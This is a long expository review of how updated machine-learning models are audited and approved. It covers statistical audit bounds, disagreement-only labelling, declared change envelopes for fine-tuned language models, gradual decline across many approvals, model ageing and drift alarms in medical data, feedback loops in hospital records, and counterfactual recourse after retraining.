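Their auditor sees the model's decisions about a random sample of people but doesn't know what kind of model made them. The owner then tells the auditor which models it might switch to, for example all decision trees up to a certain size. Ajarra and Basu call this set the strategic class. An update is property-preserving if it belongs to the class and its gap in approval rates is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the audited gap. In a *weak* audit, the auditor finds one such model. In a *strong* audit, the auditor finds all of them, and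 the owner can choose any of them. An earlier method, by Yan and Zhang (2022), accepted an update only if it repeated the old model's answers on a set of test cases. Those cases nearly determined the whole model, so the owner could change very little.

The amount of data depends on how varied the class is. The usual measure is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of points that the models in a class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three points in all eight ways, but not four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. Ajarra and Basu's *SP dimension* (for statistical parity, meaning equal approval rates) ignores differences that don't affect the gap. There are eight ways to approve or refuse two men and one woman, but these produce only five different gaps between the men's and the woman's approval rates: $-1$, $-\tfrac12$,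 $0$, $\tfrac12$ and $1$. The SP dimension is the base-2 logarithm of that count, about 2.3. It is never larger than the VC dimension.

Ajarra and Basu prove that a weak audit is possible exactly when the SP dimension is finite, and that the number of decisions the auditor needs grows at least in proportion to the SP dimension divided by $\varepsilon^2$. For a finite list of $N$ candidate models and an allowed failure probability $\delta$, their upper bound is of the order of

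$$\frac{18}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{8N}{\delta}$$

With 1,000 candidate models, a five-point tolerance and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about 86,000 decisions. Estimating the gap of one known model to the same precision takes only about 1,500. The larger figure is the worst case for vetting a whole class of future models, and a real audit might need far fewer.

These guarantees hold for any population, as long as it stays the same. They don't cover classes with infinite VC dimension, for which Ajarra and Basu prove that no sample is large enough. For other infinite classes, Ajarra and Basu replace the strong audit with an estimate of the share of the class that preserves the gap. The guarantees also concern only the size of the gap. A property-preserving update preserves the gap whether it is two points or 20, and it may approve entirely different people. In their small experiments,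 Ajarra and Basu replaced a simple model with a neural network or a random forest on two public datasets, one on criminal defendants and one on students. With 1,000 decisions, the error in the estimated gap was 2.3 points for the defendants and 0.8 for the students, according to their summary figures. Both errors are larger than the half-point tolerance they used to decide which models preserve the gap.

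### Labelling only the disagreements

An auditor who certified a model's accuracy can compare an updated version with the old one using outcomes only for the inputs on which they disagree. Where the two versions give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so those inputs don't affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose the versions disagree on 3% of 10,000 inputs, so the auditor needs 300 labels. If the new version is right on 170 of them and the old one on 130, accuracy on the 10,000 inputs has improved by 0.4 percentage points. The auditor would need the other 9,700 labels to measure how accurate each version is, but they would not change this difference. As an estimate of the improvement on future inputs, the 0.4 points has a margin of error of about a third of a point.

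Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, turns this observation into a two-stage procedure called DISCERN. In the first stage, the operator runs both versions on live inputs and counts disagreements. The error rate cannot rise by more than the disagreement rate, so if the operator will tolerate a one-point rise and the versions clearly disagree on less than 1% of inputs, the update passes without any labels. Otherwise, in the second stage, the operator labels a random sample of the disagreements and weights each by the inverse of its chance of selection.

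The operator may choose which disagreements to label using anything known beforehand, including an AI judge's opinion. A bad judge wastes labels but doesn't invalidate the result. The choice must not depend on the outcome, though, so the guarantee fails if, for example, staff label cases because users complained about them. Lenders also have no labels for applicants whom the old version refused, who may account for a large share of the disagreements.

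**When to stop.** An operator who checks the results every day and stops as soon as they look clear should not rely on an ordinary 95% interval, because every look is another chance to be misled by a fluke. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals built so that, with 95% probability, all of them contain the true value, however often anyone looks. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) simulated updates that changed exactly 2% of decisions, the limit that the test was meant to enforce. An ordinary bound recalculated after every five samples wrongly cleared 33% of these updates, while a confidence sequence wrongly cleared 0.05%.

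DISCERN keeps a sequence of interval estimates for the change in the error rate. The operator declares the update safe once the upper end of the interval falls below the tolerance, and declares a regression once the lower end rises above zero. If the tolerance is one percentage point and the update raises the error rate by half a point, both verdicts are correct, and the operator acts on whichever comes first. An update declared safe may therefore still have raised the error rate, but by less than the tolerance.

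Balachandran tested DISCERN on 785 pairs of old and new models whose true error rates were known. In the main set of 4,290 replayed audits, the interval excluded the true value once. Within 5,000 inputs, the procedure caught 651 of the 660 updates that raised the error rate by two points or more, and it raised no false alarms. With a one-point tolerance, 56% of 1,672 audits of acceptable updates finished without any labels. In the 163 audits with higher disagreement rates, the median audit used 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when the labels came from all inputs. The results were worse when the data drifted. Under sudden bursts of drift, the intervals excluded the changing true value in about 16% of runs. Restarting the sequence every 2,000 inputs reduced this to 6.5% of the restarted windows.

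The operator keeps an evidence record of each audit. It contains the tolerance, the confidence level, the final intervals from both stages, the verdict, when the audit stopped, the number of labels, how the operator chose the inputs to label, and the results for each subgroup. An outsider can recalculate from the logged data whether the interval crossed the threshold, but still has to trust that the labels are correct and that the inputs are typical of live use. Balachandran's list leaves out the version identifiers that an auditor also needs.

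### Failing to find harm

An update can improve average performance and still hurt one group. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) therefore test every group separately and keep the old version unless all groups pass. They also show that the outcome depends heavily on the criterion for passing. They require evidence that any loss is within the tolerance, whereas many teams would release an update unless a test detects harm.

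In one simulation with 32 groups of 512 examples each and a tolerance of two points, the update harmed one group by 2.2 points and helped all the others. The rule that blocked updates only when harm was detected released this one 99.7% of the time, while the rule that required evidence of safety released it 2.6% of the time. Harm is harder to detect in small or noisy samples, so the first rule becomes more lenient as the evidence gets weaker. A lender that tries many refits and releases any that passes has a similar problem. In trials with 100 slightly harmful candidates and no correction for the number of attempts, at least one candidate passed 97.5% of the time. With the correction, this fell to 3%.

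The stricter rule needs a lot of data. Zhang and colleagues applied it to small neural networks that read handwritten digits, with 35 to 37 test examples per digit and a three-point tolerance. It rejected every update, including some that improved average accuracy. Their general formula gives a margin of error of about 41 points for 36 examples at a 5% error rate. An update that changed nothing would still need about 6,700 examples per digit to have a 50% chance of passing for that digit. Most organisations don't have that many outcomes for their smaller customer groups, so they could rarely update under this rule.

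### Declared change envelopes

Most updates are meant to change a model's behavior in specific ways. A company that trains a language model on medical questions wants the model's medical answers to change and expects its legal answers to stay the same. A limit on overall disagreement between the old and new models would block the update for making the changes the company intended.

Usama and Qadir propose that the developer declare, before training, the region of inputs where behaviour should change, which they call a declared change envelope. Any changed decision outside it counts as *leakage*. The developer publishes a hash of the declaration, a short code that anyone can later recompute to confirm that nobody has edited the text. This prevents the developer from waiting for the results and drawing the region around whatever changed. The developer also has to report how much of the traffic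 the region covers, because if it covers everything, no change can count as leakage and the auditor learns nothing.

To measure leakage, the auditor runs both versions on inputs outside the region and counts how often their outputs differ, which requires no labels. If the outputs match on all of 451 inputs, the auditor can use a confidence sequence to certify, at 95% confidence, that leakage is below 2%. A test designed for a limit fixed in advance needs only 172 inputs.

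Usama and Qadir tested this on two open-weight language models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, using 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. They trained the models on medical questions, on legal questions, and on a new office rule for filing science and technology news under "Business".

| Update | Share of questions inside the region | Decisions changed inside | Leakage | Leakage with anchoring |
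|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 18.4% | 22.1% | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen, legal | 11.1% | 24.2% | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen, news filing | 8.9% | 23.7% | 21.8% | 1.6% |
| Llama, medical | 18.4% | 23.8% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Llama, legal | 11.1% | 35.9% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama, news filing | 8.9% | 25.4% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

Running the same model twice with the questions grouped differently changed fewer than 1% of decisions, so numerical noise explains little of the leakage. Most of the changed decisions lie outside each region because most of the traffic does. For example, only a third of the changes from Qwen's medical update were on medical questions.

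Average accuracy again hides this. Outside medicine, the Qwen medical update raised accuracy by 1.1 points, but about 10% of answers changed: 4.4% went from wrong to right, 3.3% from right to wrong, and 2.2% from one wrong answer to another. The news-filing update lowered Qwen's accuracy elsewhere by 10.5 points. In its training data, "Business" was always option C, and the model had partly learned to choose C. When Usama and Qadir shuffled the options, leakage fell from 21.8% to 7.9%.

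The last column of the table shows the effect of *anchoring*, which penalises the new model during training when its answer probabilities depart from the old model's on unlabelled questions in the same format. With a suitable penalty, all six updates were certified to have leakage below 5%, usually after a few hundred to two thousand unlabelled questions, and the result held on questions the researchers had set aside. The alternatives they tried, such as smaller training steps or averaging the old and new weights, either left leakage too high to certify or removed much of the change the news-filing update was meant to make. Anchoring did reduce Qwen's small medical gain.

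A 5% limit is loose by the standards of a fairness audit. If 5% of decisions change in each of two groups, a four-point gap between them can grow to 14 points. An average can also hide a concentrated effect. One anchored update to Qwen, trained to alter 400 facts, leaked only 5.3% overall but changed about 90% of the model's answers about closely related facts. The method also requires decisions that can be compared before and after an update. In open-ended chat, regrouping the prompts changed the substance of 21% of Qwen's responses and 11% of Llama's even without an update. No update could be certified in that setting. Declared envelopes therefore suit models that approve loans or sort patients much better than they suit chatbots.

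### Gradual decline through many approvals

An organisation that updates monthly makes twelve of these decisions a year. If each new version may be up to one percentage point less accurate than its predecessor, accuracy can fall from 90% to 78% in a year, even if every test result is correct.

Tests are also sometimes wrong. Suppose twelve updates are all unacceptable, and each update's test independently has a 5% chance of approving it. The chance that the tests reject all twelve is $0.95^{12}$, or 54%, so there is a 46% chance that at least one bad update passes.

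An *error budget* limits the chance of false approvals. If the organisation wants at most a 5% chance of any false approval in the year, it can run each of the twelve tests at about 0.4%. Balachandran's version covers an unlimited series of updates by giving the $k$-th update a share of the budget proportional to $1/k^2$. From a total of 5%, the first audit gets 3%, the second 0.76% and the twelfth 0.02%. Other things being equal, the twelfth audit needs only about twice as many labels as the first, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the inverse of the allowed error probability. Balachandran writes that this schedule rules out gradual decline "in the family-wise sense", meaning that it is unlikely to approve any update that exceeds its tolerance. But the permitted losses can still add up, and twelve correct verdicts of "safe" at a one-point tolerance allow a total loss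 of almost 12 points.

Drug regulators already knew the problem as *bio-creep*. If each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last one approved, a series of successful trials can lead to a poor drug. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for diagnostic software. They tested approval rules that compared new versions with different reference versions, with a tolerance of five points. In one scenario, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one of two accuracy measures and 1.25 points better on the other. The measures switched places with each update, so every two updates made both worse. In another scenario, the proposals improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between periods of decline and improvement. The table gives the sensitivity (the share of ill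 patients the software detects) of the version in use at the end.

| The new version must be acceptable compared with | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals improve, then fall and rise |
|---|---|---|
| The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| *No updates at all* | 78.8% | 69.7% |

A fixed reference prevented the slow decline but did badly in the second scenario, where the first version was so poor that a later version could lose most of the gains since then and still pass. Comparing each proposal with every version approved so far worked in both scenarios. Feng and colleagues combined this rule with an error budget, which made the software slower to accept good updates. When every proposal was a real improvement, average sensitivity over the whole run was 75.3%, compared with 79.0% for accepting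 every proposal immediately.

Zhang and colleagues mention another remedy, in which all the updates share a total allowance for losses. If one point is divided among twelve updates, each gets a twelfth of a point, and each test would need about 144 times as much data because the data required grows with the square of the precision. Testing every version against a fixed reference avoids this, because each version gets the full one-point tolerance. It still needs an error budget, since twelve of these tests can go wrong as easily as twelve tests against the latest version. The organisation must also keep the reference version in working order and label more cases as the versions diverge. If each update changes a different 3% of decisions, the twelfth disagrees with the original on 36% of 10,000 inputs, and the comparison takes 3,600 labels instead of 300.

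For an outside auditor, the natural comparison is between the current model and the version they examined. Adding up the changes from each update gives a very loose limit. If each of twelve updates can change decisions for 3% of each group, a four-point gap between groups could grow to 76 points. Comparing the two versions directly often gives a much tighter limit. Usama and Qadir applied four anchored updates to Qwen in succession, and the limits certified for each update added up to 12.0% of decisions changed outside the declared regions. Comparing the final model directly with the original let them certify a limit of 5.2%, and the measured figure was 4.3%. Without anchoring, the measured figure was 19.0%.

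Feng and colleagues' error guarantees assume a stable population. They also simulated conditions in which the better of two versions kept changing. Under the rule that compared each proposal with all earlier approvals, the updated model ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for the original version left unchanged, because bad updates had looked good when tested. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

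Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, allows the population to change, within limits, and has the approval system learn from monitoring data how readily to accept updates. The system may also decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty that the designers set in advance. Feng proves that the average loss stays within a chosen margin of that penalty, though a system that never made a prediction would also satisfy this bound. The proof assumes that the true outcomes for each period are available before the next approval decision, a condition that a lender with a twelve-month label delay cannot meet.

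## Experiments on model ageing, drift alarms and retraining

The importance of approval rules depends on how quickly a model loses accuracy without updates and how much of that loss retraining recovers. Researchers mostly study this with old data, training a model on records up to some past date and testing it on later ones. This lets them simulate years of use in a short time.

### What the 91% figure counts

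The widely repeated claim that 91% of models degrade comes from a 2022 replay experiment by Vela and colleagues. They used 32 datasets from four industries: two on the weather in Basel, four on waiting times at a hospital, 15 on flight delays at US airports and 11 on share prices. On each dataset they tried a linear regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees), gradient boosting (which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors) and a neural network. They chose data with no gaps or abrupt changes, on which every model predicted well at first.

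The procedure imitates an operator who releases a model and never updates it. In each of 20,000 simulated deployments, a program picked a random release date $t_0$, trained a model on the year before it, and tested that model on data from $\Delta$ days later. The result was the ratio of the later squared error to the error at release:

$$E_{rel}(\Delta) = \frac{\text{MSE}(t_0+\Delta)}{\text{MSE}(t_0)}$$

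A ratio of 1 means the model is as good as new, and a ratio of 2 means its squared error has doubled.

Some models hardly aged, while others got gradually worse or failed suddenly. On one dataset the linear model stayed accurate for years, but the neural network broke down after a year. In other cases the median error stayed low while the worst errors grew, so an operator watching only the median would have noticed little. Some errors rose and fell once a year, even for flight delays and hospital waits, where the raw data showed no seasonal pattern. Refitting also changed how the models used their inputs. Depending on the training date, a patient's age or sex could lengthen the predicted wait, shorten it or make no difference.

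Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon, which drift can trigger but not fully explain. However, a model that nobody updates is a fixed rule, so its expected error can change only if the data change. Their results do show that the same drift can ruin one model and leave another accurate. The drift needn't be dramatic, since some of the sudden failures they report occurred on data with moderate, predictable growth. A random forest, for instance, averages past outcomes, so it can't predict a share price higher than any in its training data.

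The 91% figure means that about 117 of 128 combinations of one model type and one dataset degraded. NannyML's *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time* (2023), a blog post from a company that makes monitoring software, applied the figure to models in general. The original paper gives no threshold for how much the error had to rise to count as degradation, so the figure may include slight increases as well as breakdowns. Flight delays and share prices account for 104 of the 128 combinations, and every model predicted a quantity rather than a yes-or-no outcome such as whether a borrower will default.

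In *Performance Estimation Methods for Diagnosing Model Quality Degradation under Covariate Shift*, Víquez Segura (2023) repeated the test on US avocado sales and New York taxi trips, this time counting any error above 15% after release as degradation. The test included only models whose average error at release was below 10%. With gradient boosting on the avocado data, only 11.7% of predictions had errors above 15%, but 91.4% of the models made at least five such predictions. On the taxi data, 22.9% of predictions had errors above 15%, and every model made at least five of them.

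"Most models degrade" and "most predictions stay good" can both be true of the same system, so a report that gives only one of them is hard to interpret. For example, if a model makes 24 weekly predictions and each has an independent 12% chance of being bad, about 95% of models will have at least one bad week. The thesis's counts don't quite fit together, since five bad weeks out of the 24 it describes would be 21% of a model's predictions.

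### Fast and slow ageing

More accurate models may lose more accuracy as data changes over time. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained a range of neural networks on data up to successive dates and tested them on every later period. One task was to tell boys from girls in US high-school portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. Convolutional networks, which look for small local patterns, reached 92.8% accuracy on portraits from their training period but averaged about 79% on later ones. The smallest of the simple networks that ignore spatial structure fell from 69.3% to about 62%. They suggest that the convolutional networks rely on details that separate the sexes sharply in one era but change with fashion.

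They therefore advise against choosing a model only by its accuracy at release. However, the convolutional networks still averaged about 17 points higher than the simple network on future portraits. Their lead disappeared only in the most distant years, when every design performed close to chance. Smaller networks of a given design also tended to decay less, which makes the effect of design hard to separate from the effect of size.

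The other two tasks used text. When predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews, the networks that best fitted the training period again aged fastest. When sorting research papers by subject, almost every design lost about three points. DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained language model, was the most stable on the reviews but one of the two least stable on the papers, so an operator can't tell how fast a design will age without testing it on the task at hand.

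Models also age at very different speeds in different fields. In *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024), detectors trained in July and early August caught only 60–75% of malicious files in some October weeks, while detectors trained in September caught over 95%. The decline wasn't steady, and in one dataset the older detectors still caught more than 80% during one week in late November. In *TabReD* (2024), a collection of industrial datasets, errors grew over time on insurance and housing data. Errors on its cooking-time data depended on the time of day, and some datasets became easier to predict.

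That last possibility complicates most measurements of ageing, since a model may do worse simply because the later data are harder. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), which studies predictions of suicide attempts, separates ageing from harder data by comparing the AUC of the old model with that of a model trained for the year being tested. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model's AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.72 over five years, but a new model trained on current data reaches only 0.75. The loss due to age is then $(0.75-0.72)/0.75$, or 4%, and retraining could recover only 0.03 of the 0.08 drop in AUC.

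*AI Gone Astray* (2022) ran a sepsis model, built to imitate a commercial product, through a decade of hospital records. The model's AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.525, close to guessing, but that drop alone doesn't show how well a new model would have done. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a study of Hong Kong hospitals, trained a model on each year's data from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on the same patients from 2018. The 2008 model had an AUC of 0.852, about 3% lower than the 2017 model's 0.878. The 2013 model had the highest AUC, at 0.881.

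### Alarms on medical images and hospital records

Because ageing varies this much, an operator would like a warning that doesn't depend on outcomes. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested such warnings on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. One monitor compressed each image into 512 numbers, another used a classifier's predictions for 14 conditions, and a third combined the two. Each monitor compared a recent batch of images with an earlier batch and raised an alarm if the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

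The combined monitor detected the arrival of COVID-19 in 2020, after a delay, while the classifier's AUC barely changed. Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking accuracy is a poor way to detect drift. The same result suggests that an alarm need not mean a loss of accuracy. The stable AUC is hard to interpret, however, because software had extracted the 14 diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and COVID-19 was not among them.

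The monitor's sensitivity also varied between groups of patients, which Kore and colleagues couldn't explain. When they added extra patients of one type to batches of 4,000 images, the combined monitor detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. With batches of 4,000 images it detected a 40% increase in men, but with batches of 500 it detected no increase in men at all. A small radiology department might take months to collect 4,000 images.

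Drift alarms can be useful even where a hospital checks diagnoses. Suppose 8% of a model's alerts for men are false, as are 20% of its alerts for women, and each month staff check a sample that is 90% men, like the hospital's patients. The sample shows a false-alert rate of 9.2%. If the patients become 90% women and staff don't change the sample, it still shows 9.2%, while the true rate is 18.8%. A drift alarm would warn staff that the sample no longer matches the patients.

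Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to predict death within two weeks. Their monitor compared the model's outputs over time and between groups. It detected differences by age, source of admission and type of hospital, but none between men and women. It also detected changes in the number of BNP and D-dimer blood tests ordered at one hospital, but not the switch to a more sensitive troponin test at two hospitals. A comparison of the whole pandemic period with earlier data found no shift, whereas a 14-day moving window found one in April 2020.

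Many of the shifts detected in this study coincided with losses of accuracy, though the losses were uneven. After the change in BNP testing, the AUC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system and by 0.23 for those with mental and neurodevelopmental disorders. An audit of the model's overall accuracy could miss such concentrated losses.

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether alarms signal harm. The researchers altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring, rotating or darkening them, and tested two classifiers on the images. One monitor tracked a summary of each classifier's internal representation, the 1,024 numbers it computes from an image before giving an answer. The other tracked the five outputs under study.

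The outputs are weighted sums of the internal numbers, so some internal changes cancel out. If an output were $h_1+h_2$, raising $h_1$ by one and lowering $h_2$ by one would leave it the same. In matrix form, the outputs are $Wh+b$, and adding any $\delta$ with $W\delta=0$ to $h$ does not change them. With 1,024 internal numbers and five outputs, there are 1,019 independent directions of this kind. Badea and colleagues used them to create drift that they knew to be harmless. They also did the reverse and raised all the outputs by a fixed amount.

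| Condition | Alarms from internal monitor | Alarms from output monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 3 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Altered images | 97% | 52% |
| Internal change, same outputs | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| All outputs raised | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Neither monitor raised many alarms when nothing had changed, although a 5% rate still means two or three false alarms a year for an operator who tests weekly. The internal monitor's alarms about changes that affect no answers are a bigger problem. The results for harmless changes were the same on two other classifiers of different designs. On those two, the internal monitor also missed every deliberate change to the outputs, while the output monitor caught all four of the larger ones. An operator therefore can't assume that the internal monitor, though more sensitive, will catch everything the output monitor does.

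Badea and colleagues also tested whether the size of a monitor's signal predicted the size of the damage, using types of image change that the prediction rule hadn't seen. For the Brier score (the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome), the shift in the average output probability predicted damage with about half the error of a simple guess based on past averages, while the internal monitor's signals did no better than the guess. For losses in AUC the order reversed, and the output signal did worse than the guess. An operator must therefore decide which kind of error matters before choosing an alarm. The two main classifiers had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the minimum of 0.75 the researchers had set in advance, so the experiment is better evidence about what alarms measure than about how they would perform in a hospital.

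### Retraining by calendar or by alarm

Whether alarms are worth having also depends on what the operator would do without them. Suppose a refit costs as much as $C$ extra errors, counting staff time and the risk of a bad release, and that a neglected model makes $r$ more errors each month than it did the month before. An operator who refits every $T$ months then bears an average monthly cost of

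$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{rT}{2}$$

which is lowest at $T=\sqrt{2C/r}$. If $C=18$ and $r=1$, the best interval is six months, at a cost of six errors a month. Refitting every three months or every twelve would cost 7.5. If accuracy always declined this steadily, a calendar would be enough. An alarm can only do better when decline is irregular, as it was for the malware detectors and many of Vela and colleagues' models.

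*When to retrain a machine learning model* treats retraining as a series of decisions. At each date, the operator keeps the old model or replaces it, and new accuracy measurements inform the next decision. The formulation applies whether the replacement is a slightly adjusted version of the old model or a model trained from scratch.

Subasri and colleagues replayed data from March 2019 to August 2020 and found that updates triggered by drift alarms gave better accuracy than updates at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days. The best version used the most recent 60 days of data and a strict alarm threshold. Training for longer at each update made the model overfit and forget earlier patterns. The team tried many settings, apparently on the same eighteen months for which it reports results, so some of the advantage may come from choosing the best settings after seeing the results. It also compared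 only accuracy and did not account for the resources each update requires.

The paper's main result is that triggered updating raised the AUC by 0.44 over a model left unchanged during the pandemic. Since an AUC can't exceed 1, the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, yet the paper reports AUCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for its main diagnostic groups. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than its size.

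Retraining helped Víquez Segura's avocado models less. He refitted each one twice, at 12-week intervals, adding the new data each time. The linear models improved with each refit. The gradient-boosted models did worst after the first refit and returned to their original level after the second, while the random forests did worst after the second. For all three types, errors still rose with time since the latest refit. But each refitted model was tested on later weeks than its predecessor, so weeks that were harder to predict may explain part of the disappointing result. The models also kept the settings chosen for the first fit.

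The length of the training period matters too. When Vela and colleagues trained a neural network on three months of weather data instead of a full year, its errors varied more with the seasons. A short window may suit a hospital in a pandemic but would be a poor choice for a business whose customers behave differently at Christmas.

### Simulated feedback in hospital records

These replays treat the records as given, but once doctors act on a model's predictions, the model affects the records that its next version learns from. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls a feedback loop self-negating when people respond to a prediction by preventing the predicted event, as when women with high pre-eclampsia scores take aspirin. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, an article on evaluating medical AI, describes a simulation with 130,000 intensive-care admissions in which acting on a model's predictions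 made them less valid over time. When treatment prompted by the model saves a patient, the records therefore show its prediction as wrong.

Mistakes can also enter the records as facts. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (2024) cites work on this risk in medicine by Adam, Chang and colleagues, whose 2022 paper calls it "error amplification". Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and a model flags 80 of them along with 70 patients who don't have it. Doctors who trust the model wrongly record sepsis in 14 of the 70 false alarms and overlook it in 5 of the 20 missed patients, so the records show 109 cases instead of 100.

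| | True value | Value in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that are right | 80 of 150 (53%) | 94 of 150 (63%) |
| Share of cases that the model flags | 80 of 100 (80%) | 94 of 109 (86%) |

The model looks better on both measures because its own errors have changed the labels used to evaluate it. Retraining on these records trains the next version to flag more patients like the 14, and an auditor who relies on the same records will also overstate the model's performance.

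One remedy is to have a doctor who hasn't seen the alerts diagnose a random sample of patients. Like the held-out groups for pre-eclampsia, this gives outcomes the model has not influenced, but no patient has to go without the alert. It still takes a lot of work, because even 200 patients are too few for a precise estimate. About 20 of them would have sepsis, so an estimate that the model catches 80% of cases would have a margin of error of roughly 18 points.

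### Fewer negative flips, and what they cost

Even when retraining works as intended, some people who used to get a correct answer will get a wrong one. A model's total score can hide these changes. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026), researchers asked Google's Gemini, a hosted language model, to classify twelve mathematics tasks before and after an update from version 2.5 Flash to 3 Flash. It got seven right each time, but the two sets of seven could have as few as two tasks in common. The update could therefore have caused between zero and five negative flips, where a correct answer becomes wrong. The researchers warn teachers that a tool with an unchanged score may behave differently on the tasks they care about.

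The change in accuracy equals the positive flips (answers corrected) minus the negative flips (answers made wrong). If an update to an image classifier corrects 6% of answers and makes 5% wrong, accuracy rises by one point. A method that cuts positive flips to 3% and negative flips to 2% keeps the whole gain and changes far fewer answers. A method that cuts both to 1% removes the gain, as does keeping the old model, which causes no flips at all. Reducing negative flips therefore lowers the updated model's accuracy only if it prevents more corrections than errors.

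Yan and colleagues, whose image classifiers disagreed only because they started from different random values, proposed training the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on images the old one got right. This leaves the new model freer to depart from the old one's mistakes. They reduced negative flips further by using a group of networks as the old model, because averaging removes some of the random differences. This protects accuracy but requires training and storing several networks. Usama and Qadir's anchoring involves a similar trade-off for language models, since it reduced unintended changes but gave up part of Qwen's small gain in medicine.

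Hospitals often use a score to decide whom to see first, so a flip may be a change in the order of patients. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023) examines how far a new model preserves the old one's correct rankings. AUC gives little information about this. If the old model ranks 80% of pairs correctly and the new one 82%, the two may both be right on as few as 62% of pairs. In that case, the new model reverses 18 of every 80 pairs that the old one ranked correctly, and a nurse who has learned when to trust the old score may be misled by the new one.

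### What a replay leaves out

Researchers clean the data before they replay them. Kore and colleagues began with 527,887 images and dropped more than half, including those with incomplete records and those from less common scanners. A live system would receive many of these images, and a new scanner is a change that a monitor should detect. Vela and colleagues excluded datasets with gaps or abrupt changes, so their results don't show how models behave when a data supply fails. Badea and colleagues used artificial changes instead. They could apply exactly the same blur to every image, but they don't claim that it reproduces a fault in any particular hospital.

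A replay also can't show how people would have responded. The doctors in the Toronto records never saw the mortality model's predictions, and nobody had to investigate its alarms or decide whether to switch it off. A simulation has to assume these responses, for instance that doctors accept one false alarm in five. If doctors accept fewer as they lose confidence in the model, or more when the ward is busy, the records and the next version of the model will change in ways the simulation didn't predict.

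*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* tested alarms on retinal images from a collection of 186,266. It recommends that, before relying on an alarm in live use, researchers work with a manufacturer to test it on shifts that a deployed product has already encountered. It adds that an external auditor may find these alarms harder to set up than the manufacturer would, because doing so requires technical knowledge of the product.

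## Experiments on explanations after retraining

An update also affects the explanations that people have already received. A lender that refuses someone a loan may have to give reasons, and it often produces them by running a second program on the model. Two kinds of explanation are common. A *feature attribution* divides a score among the inputs, so the lender can name the ones that counted most. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that companies offer a counterfactual to anyone affected by an automated decision who asks for one. If the person can make the change, it gives them *recourse*, a way to turn a refusal into an approval.

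Suppose a lender scores applicants on savings, $a$, and job stability, $b$, and approves them when $2a+b$ is at least 10. An applicant at (3, 3) scores 9, so the lender refuses the loan and advises raising $a$ by 0.5. The lender also uses SHAP, an attribution method that compares an applicant with the average. For a weighted sum, each input's share is its weight times the applicant's difference from the average. If the average applicant is at (4, 4), savings account for −2 points and job stability for −1, so the lender gives low savings as the main reason for the refusal.

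The applicant saves more and returns at (3.5, 3), exactly as advised. The lender has since retrained the model, and the score is now $1.8a+1.1b$, so the applicant gets 9.6 and is refused again. Raising $a$ by 0.75 would have passed both rules, with scores of 10.5 and 10.05, but it takes 50% more effort. Applicants whose $b$ is more than twice their $a$ score higher under the new rule. The attributions for the original application have barely changed, at −1.8 and −1.1. An auditor who compared only the ranking of reasons would not notice that the advice had stopped working.

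### How often advice fails

Most methods look for the smallest change that works, so their advice takes people only to the cut-off or just past it. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju, 2020) analyses this for a simple rule. If the search has a constant chance of stopping at each step past the cut-off, the margins by which people clear it follow an exponential distribution. If the average margin is $m$ and the cut-off then moves against applicants by a distance $\delta$, the share of advice that fails is $1-e^{-\delta/m}$. When the cut-off moves by the average margin, 63% of the advice fails.

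Rawal and colleagues also trained models on an older dataset, generated recourse, and checked it against models trained on a newer one. They used bail records from 1978 and 1980, school records from Jordan and Kuwait, and a German credit dataset before and after its errors were corrected. The table shows the share of counterfactuals generated with Wachter and colleagues' method that failed.

| Model | Bail, two years later | Students, another country | Credit, corrected data |
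|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98% | 66% | 4% |
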